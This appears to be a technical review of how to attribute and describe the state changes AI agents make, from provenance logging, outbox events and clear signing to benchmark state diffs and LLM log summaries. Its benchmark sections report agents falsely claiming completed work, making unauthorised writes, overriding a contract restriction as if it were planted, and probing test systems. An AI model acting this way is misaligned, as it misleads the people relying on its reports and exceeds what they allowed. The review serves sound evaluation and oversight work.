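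Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. Cui and colleagues had designed the scenario to produce that chain, so the runs confirm that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules give correct links in ordinary use. One rule is designed to add too many links rather than too few. When a child process ends, the software links its parent to everything the child did, even if the parent never used the output.

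The marks also disappear when the computer restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its stored information about a file. AgentLoupe likewise keeps its labels in kernel memory. These labels are attractive because of scheduled jobs, but a nightly job may easily run for a year, through many restarts, and can lose its labels in that time. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the mark on disk with the file, which adds some overhead.

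### Links on the record, and what they leave open

Links are more reliable if the software that creates them also records them. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an environment for running agents that records each step from the model's reply to the tool, and from the tool to the system call, as it happens. It also reports which pieces of the chain are missing. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that logs its own steps, marks a link between a step and a file as "observed" if the tool named the file, to distinguish it from links with weaker support. However, *Agent libOS* doesn't attempt to trace the whole machine, so it wouldn't record what a refund server or `cron` did unless somebody connected it.

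Correctly linking a change to a request doesn't establish that the request was the reason for it. Suppose a supplier asks an agent to shorten a contract, and the agent deletes the liability caps after reading a web page that recommends doing so. The deletion belongs to the supplier's request, but it might not have happened without the web page. *Agent libOS* explicitly claims only a structural connection. It mentions AttriGuard, a system that investigates reasons by replaying the situation under changed conditions to see whether the agent still makes the same tool call.

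Accuracy figures are lacking across the field. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs dependencies from agents' logs, points out that there are no benchmarks with known correct answers for this kind of work. Building one seems feasible. Researchers could run a hundred requests one at a time on a private copy of a system, so that every change must come from the request in progress. They could then run the same requests together and count how many changes each tool assigns to the right request. Agents act differently from run to run, so the second run would have to replay the tool calls recorded in the first.

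### Transactions and cases

A database transaction is a group of changes that a program submits to be carried out together or not at all. The database gives each transaction a number. The refund tool put the new refund row and its two ledger rows in one transaction, number 88213, so nobody has to infer that the three belong together.

However, the unit the tool declares suits the software and may not match the action the manager has in mind. One refund has two transaction numbers if the tool changes the status of order 7741 in a separate transaction a moment later, and forty refunds share a number if an end-of-day job settles them in one transaction. The transaction number also doesn't help with attribution. The tool probably logs in to the database under one account for everybody, so the kettle and the lamp would both appear as the work of "refund_service".

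Companies faced both problems long before they used agents. The field of process mining reconstructs how a business works from the data its systems record. *Extraction, correlation, and abstraction of event data for process mining* (Diba et al., 2020) reviews the three steps that prepare this data. Correlation means finding the events that belong to one case, and for a shop the obvious case is an order. Searching for order 7741 would bring together the payment, the delivery, the complaint and the refund, even if they were recorded in different transactions.

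Abstraction is necessary because a company's systems record events at different levels of detail. Most process-mining methods assume that all events are recorded at the same level, as van Zelst, Mannhardt and colleagues (2020) observe. The shop's support software might record one event, "ticket closed", where the database records four row changes. Someone has to bring the two to the same level before comparing them.

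Grouping by order still doesn't separate two requests about the same order. If one agent refunds the kettle in the morning and another refunds the delivery charge in the afternoon, both refunds belong to case 7741. To tell them apart, the shop can give every request a number and have each program pass it on to the next. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse, a tool for recording agent runs, can follow work between programs this way, but only if each program passes the identifier along, which isn't automatic when the programs communicate through a file. If the refund tool stores the request number in the refund row, the number remains there when the end-of-day job settles that row together with thirty-nine others.

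## Can the application state what its own changes mean?

The programmers who wrote the shop's refund tool knew that 4820 meant $48.20 and that "pending" meant the provider had not confirmed anything yet. A stranger reading the database has to work out both. The software that makes a change could save them that work by also recording what the change means. Many programs already do some of this in their log files.

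### Joining an application's log to the system's

Hassan and colleagues built OmegaLog on the observation that developers have already put much of a program's meaning into its log messages. Their main example is an online shop whose administrator discovers that somebody has defaced the site and posted customer data publicly. The attack was one of the tens of thousands of requests the shop gets each day. HAProxy distributes incoming requests, Apache runs the web pages, and PostgreSQL stores the data. Each program keeps its own log.

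The administrator searches the database log and finds a query for a user's details and the passwords in the accounts table. An attacker had entered database commands in a web form, and the site passed them to the database without checking them. But the database log doesn't show where the query came from. The same search of Apache's log finds nothing, because the attacker sent the commands in the body of the request and Apache logged only the web address. HAProxy's log contains the attacker's network address along with every other visitor's, but no entry in any of the three logs links the query to a particular request.

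System-call records, by contrast, connect the three programs but don't contain the text of the query. Dependency explosion also leaves thousands of possible origins for the query.

Before the programs run, OmegaLog searches each program's binary, the compiled file that the computer executes, for the places that write log messages. It recognises these places because they use common logging functions or write to the directory `/var/log/`. For each place it recovers a template, such as "PAM: password from user %.12s accepted", in which the program later replaces `%.12s` with a name. It also works out the orders in which the templates can occur. This analysis took a little over an hour for PostgreSQL and needs repeating only when the program changes.

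While the programs run, added kernel code intercepts every system call that writes data. If the data is a log message, this code adds the time and the IDs of the process and thread that wrote it, then copies the result into the system's audit log. When an investigator later asks about an event, OmegaLog matches the messages to the templates, uses their order to tell where one request ends and the next begins, and attaches each request's messages to the provenance graph.

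In the shop, the graph now leads from the malicious query to Apache's handling of a page called `user.php`, and from there to the HAProxy entry with the attacker's address. A second search, starting from the defaced home page, shows that the attacker changed it through a file-manager plugin. OmegaLog slowed the programs by 4% on average. Hassan and colleagues manually checked the graphs of their attack scenarios, but they don't report how often OmegaLog attaches a message to the wrong request in ordinary traffic.

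How much OmegaLog adds to the graph of the refund depends on what the tool's programmers chose to log. If the tool writes "refund 5512 created, order 7741, 48.20 USD, pending", OmegaLog could attach that line to process 4127, and a refund of $84.20 would then produce a different graph. If the tool writes only "POST /refunds 201", the graph gains only part of a web address and a success code.

Hassan and colleagues found that 15 of 79 long-running Linux applications did not log a meaningful message for each new piece of work. Twelve of those 15 were among the 17 programs with a graphical interface, and none of the PDF readers logged the opening of a file. If word processors are similar, OmegaLog would help less with the contract than with the refund. OmegaLog can also miss messages that programs do log. It recovered only 64% of PostgreSQL's message templates and 31% of those in the download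 program wget, because both programs pass messages through a translation library that the analysis could not handle.

### An event in the same transaction

A log message is usually free text, and a programmer can reword it at any time. A domain event is more deliberate. The application writes it in business terms alongside the row changes that carry it out. Other programs act on these events. For example, the shop's warehouse software might respond to "RefundIssued" by opening a return for the broken kettle.

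The application can save the rows but fail to send the event, or the reverse. Suppose the refund tool saves the rows and then sends the event to a message broker, a service that passes messages between programs. If the tool crashes in between, the database contains a refund with no matching event. If the tool sends the event first and the database then rejects the rows, the broker has an event for a refund that the database doesn't contain.

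The transactional outbox pattern prevents both. *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes an application that stores the event in an extra table, the outbox, in the same transaction as the rows. The database saves the event and the rows together or saves none of them. A separate program called a relay then sends the event to the broker.

Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* gives the default columns for Debezium, a tool that can serve as the relay. They hold an identifier for the event, the kind of thing it concerns, that thing's own identifier, the type of event and its contents. With these columns, transaction 88213 would gain one entry, abridged here:

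```
table public.outbox: INSERT: id:'9f1c...' aggregatetype:'order' aggregateid:'7741'
  type:'RefundIssued' payload:'{"amount":"48.20", "currency":"USD", "item":"kettle",
  "reason":"arrived broken", "provider_ref":"R-301"}'
```

This event supplies much of what the row changes lacked, including the kettle's name and the currency of the amount. It has the same transaction number as the rows, so nobody has to match them by time or text.

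Saving the event and the rows together doesn't guarantee that they agree, though. The tool's code fills in the amount twice, once in cents and once in dollars. A conversion mistake could produce an event for $4.82 and a row for 4820 cents, and the database would save both.

Events can also be sent twice or missed after the transaction. Richardson points out that if the relay crashes after sending an event but before recording that it did, it will send the event again. Counting messages would then give two kettle refunds, although the event's identifier shows that the second is a duplicate. According to Decodable, a relay that checks the outbox at intervals can miss events when transactions overlap, so it is better to read them from the database's log.

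The outbox table may be empty even when everything has worked. Decodable describes one technique that inserts the event and deletes it within the same transaction, which keeps the table small but leaves both operations in the log. Another uses a PostgreSQL function to write the event straight into the log without putting it in a table. In either case, a state diff would not show the event, so anyone who wants to use the event later has to save it from the log before the database discards the old entries.

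The name "RefundIssued" can mislead as well. When the database saves this transaction, the refund is still pending. The programmers may have meant that the shop has sent the instruction, but the manager may think the customer has the money. Clearer names would be "RefundRequested" at this point and "RefundSucceeded" or "RefundFailed" once the provider reports the result.

The all-or-nothing guarantee does not extend to the provider either. Cloud Creativity's *Transactional Outbox* makes this point about mail services and message queues, which are outside the database transaction, so their actions stand even if the transaction fails. If the refund tool crashes after the provider has accepted the request but before the database saves anything, the customer may get $48.20 while the shop has no row or event recording the refund.

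### Guessing the event from the rows

A shop whose software writes no domain events can still use change data capture, which reads every insertion, update and deletion from the database's log and passes it on to other programs. The refund tool doesn't have to change, but somebody has to infer the event from these records.

The meaning of a change is sometimes easy to infer from the captured record. Kislay Verma's *Domain Events versus Change Data Capture* gives the example of a cancelled order. Change data capture records that the "state" field of order 12345 went from "in progress" to "cancelled", while the domain event has the type "order cancelled". The inference is harder in an example from CodeOpinion, a site about software design, where the captured change supports only "ProductChanged" but the useful event would have been "InventoryAdjusted".

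Different events could leave rows like the kettle's, with the same amount. The obvious guess is that the shop requested a refund of $48.20. But the programmers might also use the refunds table for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes the money back, or a clerk might use it to note a refund that a colleague has paid in cash. With domain events, the software could have recorded which of these happened, using a name such as "ChargebackReceived" or "CashRefundRecorded".

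Verma's claim that only the application can translate the database's terms into those of the business seems too strong. Decodable describes an alternative, stream processing, in which a separate program combines changes from several tables into events. If only one part of the shop's code inserts refund rows, a fixed rule over those rows can name the event correctly every time. But whoever writes the rule has to know that no other code inserts them, and has to find out when that stops being true. Thoughtworks' *Puncturing encapsulation with change data capture* criticises this kind of dependence, which ties other programs to the way one application stores its data.

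Unlike events, captured row changes don't depend on anyone remembering to write them. Richardson lists the outbox's main drawback as the risk that a developer updates the database and forgets to write the event. Someone with a database password can also change a row without running the shop's code. It makes sense to keep both row changes and events, because a program can then flag every transaction that changed rows but wrote no event, and a description of the task can list those changes as unexplained.

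### Explaining a change in advance

Developers can also explain a whole class of changes once, before anyone makes them. The clearest example comes from Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement) that also runs programs called smart contracts. To use a smart contract, a person approves a transaction in a wallet, an app or device that holds their private key. The instructions to the contract, known as call data, are a string of bytes. Approving them without reading them is called blind signing. People have approved transactions that differed from what they were shown, and *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) says that blind signing has contributed to billions of dollars in losses.

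An earlier standard, EIP-712, lets wallets show labelled fields instead of bytes. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls this a step forward but not enough. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, give three reasons: programmers choose the field names for other programmers, an integer may stand for a percentage or a date, and nobody can read an amount of a digital currency without knowing how many decimal places that currency uses. The column of cents in the refunds table raises the same problem.

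Their proposal, which is still officially a draft, adds a descriptor, a file that tells wallets how to display each of a contract's functions. One example covers a function called `transfer`, which takes a recipient and an amount, and gives the template "Send {value} to {to}". A wallet applies it as follows:

1. It checks that the transaction is addressed to a contract listed in the descriptor, on the listed blockchain.
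2. It computes a short code from the function's name and the types of its inputs, here `0xa9059cbb`, and looks for that code in the call data.
3. It reads the recipient and the amount from the remaining bytes.
4. It places the decimal point, adds the currency's symbol and replaces the recipient's address with a name if it has a trusted one.
5. It fills in the template, or shows only the word "Send" if this fails.

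With six decimal places, a raw value of 1000000 becomes 1. For a similar descriptor, Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* shows the result as sending 1 USDT, a digital currency, to "vitalik.eth". The first check matters because a different contract could have a function with the same name and inputs that does something else. In L(R, C) = E, the descriptor is a piece of C that also specifies which records it applies to.

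Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its descriptors, since they know best how people will use the contract. But anyone can submit a descriptor to the public registry, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*, so being listed there is weak evidence that a descriptor is right. According to Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, independent auditors can publish attestations, which are statements that a descriptor faithfully represents what the contract does. Each wallet's makers then choose whose attestations to accept.

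Use of clear signing is still limited. Ledger introduced it in 2023, and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain, became steward of the registry in May 2026. Bankless' *Ethereum's Clear Signal* reports that more than 40 protocols had published descriptors by then, including large ones such as Uniswap and Aave. That figure doesn't show what share of transactions the descriptors cover. QuickNode's *What is ERC-7730?* calls Ledger's the clearest implementation in actual use. In *EIP-7730*, the public discussion of the standard, one participant expects people to keep falling back on blind signing for many years.

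The same participant raises a problem with hacked contracts. If auditors withdraw their attestation, the wallet only stops showing a description, and a user accustomed to blind signing may approve the transaction anyway. The participant would rather have the registry mark the contract as malicious.

A correct descriptor can also go out of date. QuickNode warns that developers may upgrade a contract while the old descriptor keeps producing a readable but wrong sentence. A transaction can also trigger further calls that do more than the visible function suggests.

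Even an accurate sentence describes only what the user is about to authorise. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, gives the example "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". This states the terms of a trade between two digital currencies, but the user still has to find out whether the trade went through and at what price. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published a post on why a valid signature doesn't always produce the result the user wanted. The Foundation is exploring assertions, which are conditions attached to a transaction that would enforce its final outcome.

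The shop could write a similar descriptor for its refunds table, specifying that `amount_cents` is in hundredths of a dollar and that "pending" means unconfirmed. This would also make old rows readable, including any saved before the shop introduced domain events. But a descriptor that only formats the refund row couldn't supply the word "kettle", because the row doesn't contain it.

### Changes no application describes

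All these methods work only with software that programmers have prepared to describe its own changes. Suppose the agent that shortens the contract writes a short Python script instead of opening a word processor. The script unpacks the .docx file, deletes the paragraph, renumbers the clauses and repacks the file. A word processor with change tracking on would at least have marked the deletion. The script leaves a series of file writes, and no programmer has prepared a description of what they mean.

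OmegaLog would not fill this gap because it can analyze only programs compiled from C or C++. It also needs those programs to write log messages. Hassan and colleagues note that malicious software may write none, in which case OmegaLog treats the whole run as a single unit. That grouping might be reasonable for a short script, but the unit would have no name.

The agent could make its script write a log message, such as "Removed redundant boilerplate". That message would still be the agent's self-report, but readers could easily mistake it for an application's statement, particularly if it appeared in the same log as messages from PostgreSQL.

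The shop can avoid much of this by giving the agent the refund tool but no database password. Every refund the agent makes then goes through code that writes the event. But the agent can then do only what the shop has built tools for, and part of the appeal of agents is that they can handle tasks nobody planned for.

### When the statement is independent of the agent

An application's statement is independent of the agent if somebody else wrote the code, the agent cannot alter that code or its output, and the values in the statement come from somewhere other than the agent. The last condition can hold for one part of an event and fail for another, as it does in the kettle's "RefundIssued":

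| Part of the event | Where the value comes from | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Type: "RefundIssued" | The part of the tool's code that ran | The tool carried out its refund procedure |
| Amount: 48.20 | The agent's request, which the tool passed to the provider | The amount the shop asked for, which may be the wrong amount |
| Item: "kettle" | The shop's order lines, looked up by a line number from the agent | The line the agent chose |
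| Reason: "arrived broken" | Text that the agent entered | What the agent entered |
| Provider's reference: R-301 | The provider's reply | The provider answered the request |

The shop can make some of these stronger. If the tool looks up the price of the chosen order line and refuses any other amount, the agent can no longer refund $84.20 for a $48.20 kettle, though it could still choose the wrong line.

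The other conditions fail more often with coding agents. The agent that uses a refund tool may also maintain it, and so may have written the line of code that produces "RefundIssued". An agent that can insert rows into the outbox can announce a refund without making one. An agent could also deploy a smart contract and submit its descriptor, which is a good reason to want attestations from somebody else. OmegaLog doesn't protect against this, because Hassan and colleagues assume that the logs are intact and that nobody has taken control of the programs that write them.

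The event also isn't an independent check on the rows, even though the agent didn't write it. The refund tool wrote both, so a fault in the tool can affect both in the same way. If the tool's settings contained the test account's key, the tool would save a refund row and a "RefundIssued" event that agree with each other. But the provider's list of live refunds, which neither the agent nor the tool wrote, would not include the kettle refund.

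## Can fixed rules turn a difference in state into a named outcome?

Even when an application writes no domain events, its changes follow regular patterns. Every partial refund at the shop adds one refund row and two ledger rows and changes the status of one order. Someone who knows this pattern can write it down once, and a program can then look for it in any task's state diff.

Pysklo and colleagues use rules of this kind to score agents. Their benchmark, Agent-Diff, has 224 tasks on working copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking and Google Calendar. Each task has a list of assertions about the state diff. An assertion specifies a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, conditions on the fields, and how many rows must meet them. Task writers can also name fields to ignore, such as a timestamp that differs on every run.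 The task fails if the diff contains any other change that no assertion covers, even if the agent did everything the user wanted.

### Four rules for one refund

For the kettle, the assertions could look like this:

| Rule | Change | Table | Conditions | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | added | refunds | order_id = 7741, amount_cents = 4820, state = "pending" | 1 |
| 2 | added | ledger | account = "refunds", side = "debit", amount_cents = 4820 | 1 |
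| 3 | added | ledger | account = "provider_balance", side = "credit", amount_cents = 4820 | 1 |
| 4 | updated | orders | id = 7741, status = "partially_refunded" | 1 |

The ignored fields would be the time of the last update and the row numbers that the database assigns.

Now suppose that the agent gets it right once, refunds the kettle twice on another occasion, and on a third confuses order 7741 with order 7714. The rules give these results:

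| | Correct | Duplicate refund | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 row, holds | 2 rows, fails | 0 rows, fails |
| Rule 2 | 1 row, holds | 2 rows, fails | 1 row, holds |
| Rule 3 | 1 row, holds | 2 rows, fails | 1 row, holds |
| Rule 4 | 1 row, holds | 1 row, holds | 0 rows, fails |
| Changes left over | None | One refund row, two ledger rows | Refund row and new status for order 7714 |
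| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Rules 2 and 3 hold for the wrong order because the ledger rows don't include an order number. Agent-Diff gives partial credit, so this could have earned the agent half marks for refunding a stranger. The scoring formula prevents that:

score = c × (number of assertions that hold)

where c is 1 if the assertions and ignored fields account for every change, and 0 otherwise. The leftover changes to order 7714 set c to 0.

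The rules can still pass a bad refund. If the tool used the test account's key, the rows would be the same and all four rules would hold. They would also hold if order 7741 included a lamp at $48.20 and the agent refunded the lamp instead. The rules can also fail a good refund. If the provider confirms at once and the tool stores "succeeded" instead of "pending", rule 1 matches nothing. The rules' author could allow both values, but has to anticipate this case.

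### From a test to a description

A pass doesn't tell the manager what happened unless she also reads the rules. To get a description, the author can replace the expected values with variables and attach a sentence:

```
FOR EACH new refunds row with order_id = X, amount_cents = A, state = "pending"
IF   the ledger has a matching debit and credit of A
AND  order X now has the status "partially_refunded"
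THEN write: "Refund of $(A / 100) recorded on order X. Not yet confirmed."
```

For the correct end state, this produces "Refund of $48.20 recorded on order 7741. Not yet confirmed." For the duplicate, it produces the same sentence twice, and for the wrong order, the sentence with 7714 instead of 7741. All three descriptions are accurate. The program can't determine which one the manager wanted, because the rule no longer includes the order number and the amount. She has to notice the mistake herself, and 7714 is easy to misread as 7741. Adding the customer's name from the orders table to the sentence would help.

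In Agent-Diff, a change that matches no rule would fail the task. A program that describes changes can instead list it as unexplained. This also lets fixed rules support a statement about what did not change, which is otherwise hard to get from records. If the diff covers every table that concerns the order and no change is unexplained, the program can report to the manager that the rest of the order is unchanged.

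### What state-based tests have found about agents

*ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business cases, including refunds, hotel bookings and requests for computer access. Each case has a single reference end state. When the agent finishes, a program compares the database with the reference and lists the fields that differ. Eighteen models attempted each case 20 times. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but solved only 241 cases all 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 476 cases at least once but only 68 every time.

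Most of the failures would have looked like finished work. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models, 81% ended with a normal closing message after at least one call to a tool that changes data. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The comparison with the reference found a wrong value in 78% of the failed attempts and an unwanted extra change in 43%.

In one case, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asks for permission to edit. The tool returns an error because he already has some access, but the agent tells him it has updated his access. The comparison with the reference state shows a missing row with his employee number, the name of the application and the level of access he asked for. This is close to a usable description because the reference state supplied these details.

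An agent can also do the requested work and then something more. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one of them, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models tested also commented on a linked internal ticket. Each task specifies which writes the user has authorised, and a program computes

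unauthorised writes = writes made ∖ (authorised writes ∪ routine bookkeeping)

The bookkeeping exception is narrow. For example, an agent may mark a message as read if it also replied to that message. The program goes through the writes one by one, so it would catch a comment that the agent added and then deleted, which a state diff would miss.

Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised write. This figure includes runs from 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the agent is supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run counts as having met the goal, and any write counts as unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised write, which is the better estimate of how often an agent that completes a clear request also goes beyond what was asked.

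*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compares snapshots from before and after each of 44 tasks in imitations of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. Twenty-four of the tasks contain some harm for the agent to avoid, and are scored from −1 to 1, with 0 for doing nothing. Agents given detailed instructions for the services and a list of general rules completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and did something harmful in 7% to 33% of their attempts at the other 24. The most successful models were not consistently the safest.

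In one task, which resembles the contract example, a legal review document forbids any amendment to a set of contracts until the client has been notified. In an agent program called OpenClaw, the model GLM-5 broke this rule in 67% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But when Sonnet ran in a different program, Claude Code, it identified the restriction, dismissed it as an instruction somebody had planted in the document, and changed all five contracts. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke violations, so the rates in everyday work could be quite different.

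### How good are the rules?

All of these results measure agents, on the assumption that the rules are correct. SABENCH has the most direct evidence on the rules themselves. Three volunteers judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 writes, without seeing the program's verdicts. There was a clear majority on 78 writes, and the program agreed with the majority on 72 of those, or 92%. The program had flagged the other six, which most of the volunteers considered authorised. The remaining 28 writes, more than a quarter of the total, had no clear majority to compare with the program's verdicts.

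The results also depend on which writes the rules count as unauthorised. Under the default rules, 15.2% of all SABENCH runs included an unauthorised write. If the rules allow any extra change to an object the user had already authorised the agent to change, the figure is 13.3%. If they count only writes that people outside the organisation can see, it is 7.6%. The program applies each version of the rules to the same runs with perfect consistency, so its consistency doesn't help in choosing between them.

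Thinkingbox mostly avoids this problem by leaving out cases with more than one defensible outcome. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a person who delegates real work can't leave those cases out. In 477 of the 507 cases, the program doesn't check the agent's final message, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that makes the right changes and then misreports them can still pass.

Some effects are never recorded in the tables that the rules examine. Agent-Diff's copies of the office services leave out internal side effects such as notifications because the agent can't see them. If an agent moves a meeting with forty guests, the diff contains only one updated row, even though the forty emails may be what the user most needs to know about.

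Rules about the end state also miss attempts that change nothing. The ClawsBench researchers read the agents' transcripts and found that agents had probed the test system, for instance by trying to open its databases. Transcripts were also needed to explain failures, because a state diff can show that a meeting is missing from the calendar but not whether the agent misread the request or called the wrong function. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model label 4,032 transcripts to sort failures by cause.

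### Comparing structure instead of lines

A program can pair the old and new versions of order 7741 by their key. Lines of code and paragraphs of a contract usually have no key, so a comparison program first has to work out which old part corresponds to which new part.

Comparing line by line works badly when something moves. If a programmer moves a twelve-line function from the top of a file to the bottom, the comparison typically shows twelve deleted lines and twelve new ones. A structure-aware program instead turns each version into a syntax tree, in which the function is a branch and its statements are smaller branches. A common method then proceeds as follows:

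1. Pair the largest identical branches, wherever they are in the two trees.
2. Pair the remaining branches if enough of their contents match. A usual measure is 2c / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of parts in the two branches and c is the number of parts they share.
3. Report old branches without a partner as deletions and new ones without a partner as insertions. Report pairs in different places as moves, and pairs with different contents as edits.

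The function now appears as one move. Most changes in spacing disappear altogether, because the tree doesn't include them.

The same method works on the contract, with clauses as branches. Pairing clauses by text matches the old clause 12 with the new clause 11, and so on up to the old clause 19 and the new clause 18. Only the old clause 11 has no partner, so the program can report "clause 11 deleted, clauses 12 to 19 renumbered". A program that paired clauses by number would report that the agent had rewritten clauses 11 to 18 and deleted clause 19.

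Knowing the structure can even reveal a change in a clause the agent never touched. Suppose clause 6 contains the hand-typed words "subject to clause 14". Its text is the same in both versions, but the reference now points to what used to be clause 15. A program that follows each reference in both versions can report this by a fixed rule.

However, the size of a structural change doesn't reliably indicate its importance. Suppose the agent had kept the cap, "The supplier's liability is limited to the fees paid in the past twelve months", and inserted "not" before "limited". The old sentence has 14 words and the new one 15, so their similarity is 28/29, or about 97%. The program would report a one-word edit, but the sentence would now mean the opposite. Moving a line of code can be just as serious, for instance if the line that sends a refund ends up above the line that checks the amount.

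How far a rule can get with the deleted clause depends on what else it has to work with:

| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Clause 11 deleted, clauses 12 to 19 renumbered" | The two versions of the file |
| "The liability cap in clause 11 was deleted" | A label for clause 11, perhaps from the template that the supplier used |
| "The contract no longer contains a liability cap" | A way to recognise a cap in any wording, anywhere in the contract |
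| "The supplier's liability is now uncapped" | The governing law as well, and the client's agreement to the new draft |

For the third statement, a program could search for phrases such as "limited to" and "shall not exceed". Finding one in a sentence about liability is decent evidence that a cap remains, but a lawyer can write a cap without either phrase, so finding none is weaker evidence that no cap remains. Checking the fourth statement requires interpreting the whole contract under a particular law, which a better method of comparing the two files won't do.

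### Signatures learned from examples

A program can also learn rules from examples. SemFlow, which distinguishes a WinSCP upload from a login, learns its signatures from sample runs, so nobody has to write down which functions matter. Kavousi and colleagues' signature for a Firefox download includes starting a background thread, writing a temporary file, renaming it, and adding an entry to the download history.

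A signature's accuracy depends on the sample runs. If somebody saved a bookmark during the download runs but not during the comparison runs, the bookmark events stay in the signature, and SemFlow would then label later bookmarks as downloads. Signatures are also specific to a program version, so the engineer has to repeat the training after an update, although the clicks can be automated.

Kavousi and colleagues report very few false labels, but the labels are broad. The operation they list for Microsoft Word is "Type and Save". If the agent edited the contract in Word, that label might be correct, but it would be the same whether the agent had fixed a comma or deleted the liability cap. If the agent used a Python script instead, even a label that broad would be doubtful, because very different scripts can run through the same interpreter functions.

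### What the rules cost

A fixed rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same diff, and anyone who doubts the result can read the rule. If the shop's bookkeeper thinks a pending refund shouldn't be called a refund, she can point to the line that is wrong. Once somebody corrects that line, the correction applies to every later description.

But somebody has to write the rules for each schema, the arrangement of tables and columns in a particular database. The shop would need rules for exchanges, vouchers, cancelled orders and corrected addresses as well as refunds. Another shop couldn't reuse the refund rules if it stored refunds differently. The five services that ClawsBench imitates accept 198 kinds of request between them, and an office might use other programs too.

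Rules also need upkeep. If the shop's programmers rename the column `amount_cents`, the refund rule stops matching and every refund shows up as unexplained, which somebody will soon notice. Recording chargebacks the same way as refunds would be worse, because the rule would still match and describe each chargeback as a refund.

Rules are easier to apply in a benchmark than in a working shop, where a program first has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. The author of a benchmark task also knows the right outcome before the agent starts. In Agent-Diff, language models drafted the assertions together with the tasks, and people then checked the tasks. Nobody can write such assertions for "shorten this contract", because two competent editors would produce different contracts and both could be right.

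The parts of the benchmarks that carry over to open-ended work are the rule with variables and the list of changes no rule explains. They suit frequent, uniform changes such as refunds and bookings, where one rule may serve thousands of tasks, much better than a single edit to a contract. People will write rules for common changes first, so the unexplained list will tend to collect the unusual ones. If the agent deletes a customer's account while refunding the kettle, and no rule covers deleted accounts, the refund gets a clear sentence but the deletion appears as a raw row.

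## How accurate are language models at describing change records?

A language model can describe a change that no rule covers, such as the deleted customer account. Its training text contained many tables called "customers" and many descriptions of what happens when somebody deletes a row from one, so nobody has to foresee this particular change. *SmartGuard* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model on audit logs for this reason.

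A language model usually produces a sentence whether or not the records support it. Its unsupported sentences look just like its supported ones, so the reader needs to know how often the model is wrong. In a rule-based description, a row that matches no rule is left visibly unexplained.

### From records to prose

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *LLM4Log*, reviewed 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 on analysing logs with language models. Programs that summarise logs typically follow a pattern they call "structure-then-generate". The program organises the records, selects the ones that seem to matter, and only then has a model write the prose. For the kettle refund, the steps might look like this:

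| Step | What happens to the refund's records | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Order and group | A program collects the records with order number 7741 and sorts them by time | The two ledger rows, which have no order number |
| Select | The program drops routine entries, such as network reads, and keeps the refund row and the order's new status | Anything the program wrongly treats as routine |
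| Generate | The model receives the selected records, perhaps with definitions of the columns, and writes the description | Details the model leaves out to keep the text short |

By the last step, the model may receive only a dozen lines from a log of many thousands. It can't report records it never received, and nothing in its input shows that they are missing. Ma and colleagues therefore conclude in their review that how the logs are prepared often limits the quality of a summary more than the model's writing does.

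Many selection methods come from security, where the unusual records are the interesting ones. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) describes a system that writes reports on intrusions. It turns an audit log into a provenance graph, and a neural network trained only on harmless activity flags the processes, files and connections that behave unusually. The system builds a smaller graph around each flagged item, scores these graphs, discards those below a threshold, and writes out the rest as text in chronological order. A language model summarises each one, identifies signs of an attack, assigns them to attack stages, and combines the summaries into a report. The system can also query the full graph for more context.

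The manager needs to know about both the kettle refund and the deleted customer account. This filter would discard the refund as normal because the shop makes refunds every day. A program that instead selects by relevance to the task, keeping whatever concerns refunds or order 7741, will keep the refund row but may drop the deleted account.

If the selected records are still too long for the model, the program may split them and give the model one piece at a time. For example, if the refund row is in the first piece and the provider's rejection, which came an hour later, is in the ninth, the model never processes the two together. It could then describe a pending refund in one paragraph and a failed refund in another without connecting them.

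Even when a description omits nothing, it may not be much easier to understand than the records. Zhang and colleagues split a log by thread, because the events in one thread usually belong together and number fewer than ten, and then have a model describe each group. In their example, the record is (path1, read, getReadableDatabase(), write, b.txt), and the model describes it as path1 using `getReadableDatabase()` to read and then writing to b.txt. This is accurate, but it leaves the semantic gap almost unchanged. A model can avoid most errors by staying this close to the records, so a low error rate is useful only if the description also states the effect.

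### Five kinds of error

A model that does try to describe the effect can go wrong in five main ways:

| Error | What the records support | Faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A refund row, two ledger rows and a new order status | "The agent issued the refund and sent the customer an apology." |
| Omission | Clause 11 deleted, clauses 12 to 19 renumbered | "The agent renumbered eight clauses." |
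| Wrong object | A refund on order 7741 | "The agent requested a $48.20 refund on order 7714." |
| Wrong scope | A refund of $48.20 on an order of $120.00 | "The agent requested a refund of order 7741." |
| Completion claimed for a pending change | A refund row with the state "pending" | "The customer has received $48.20." |

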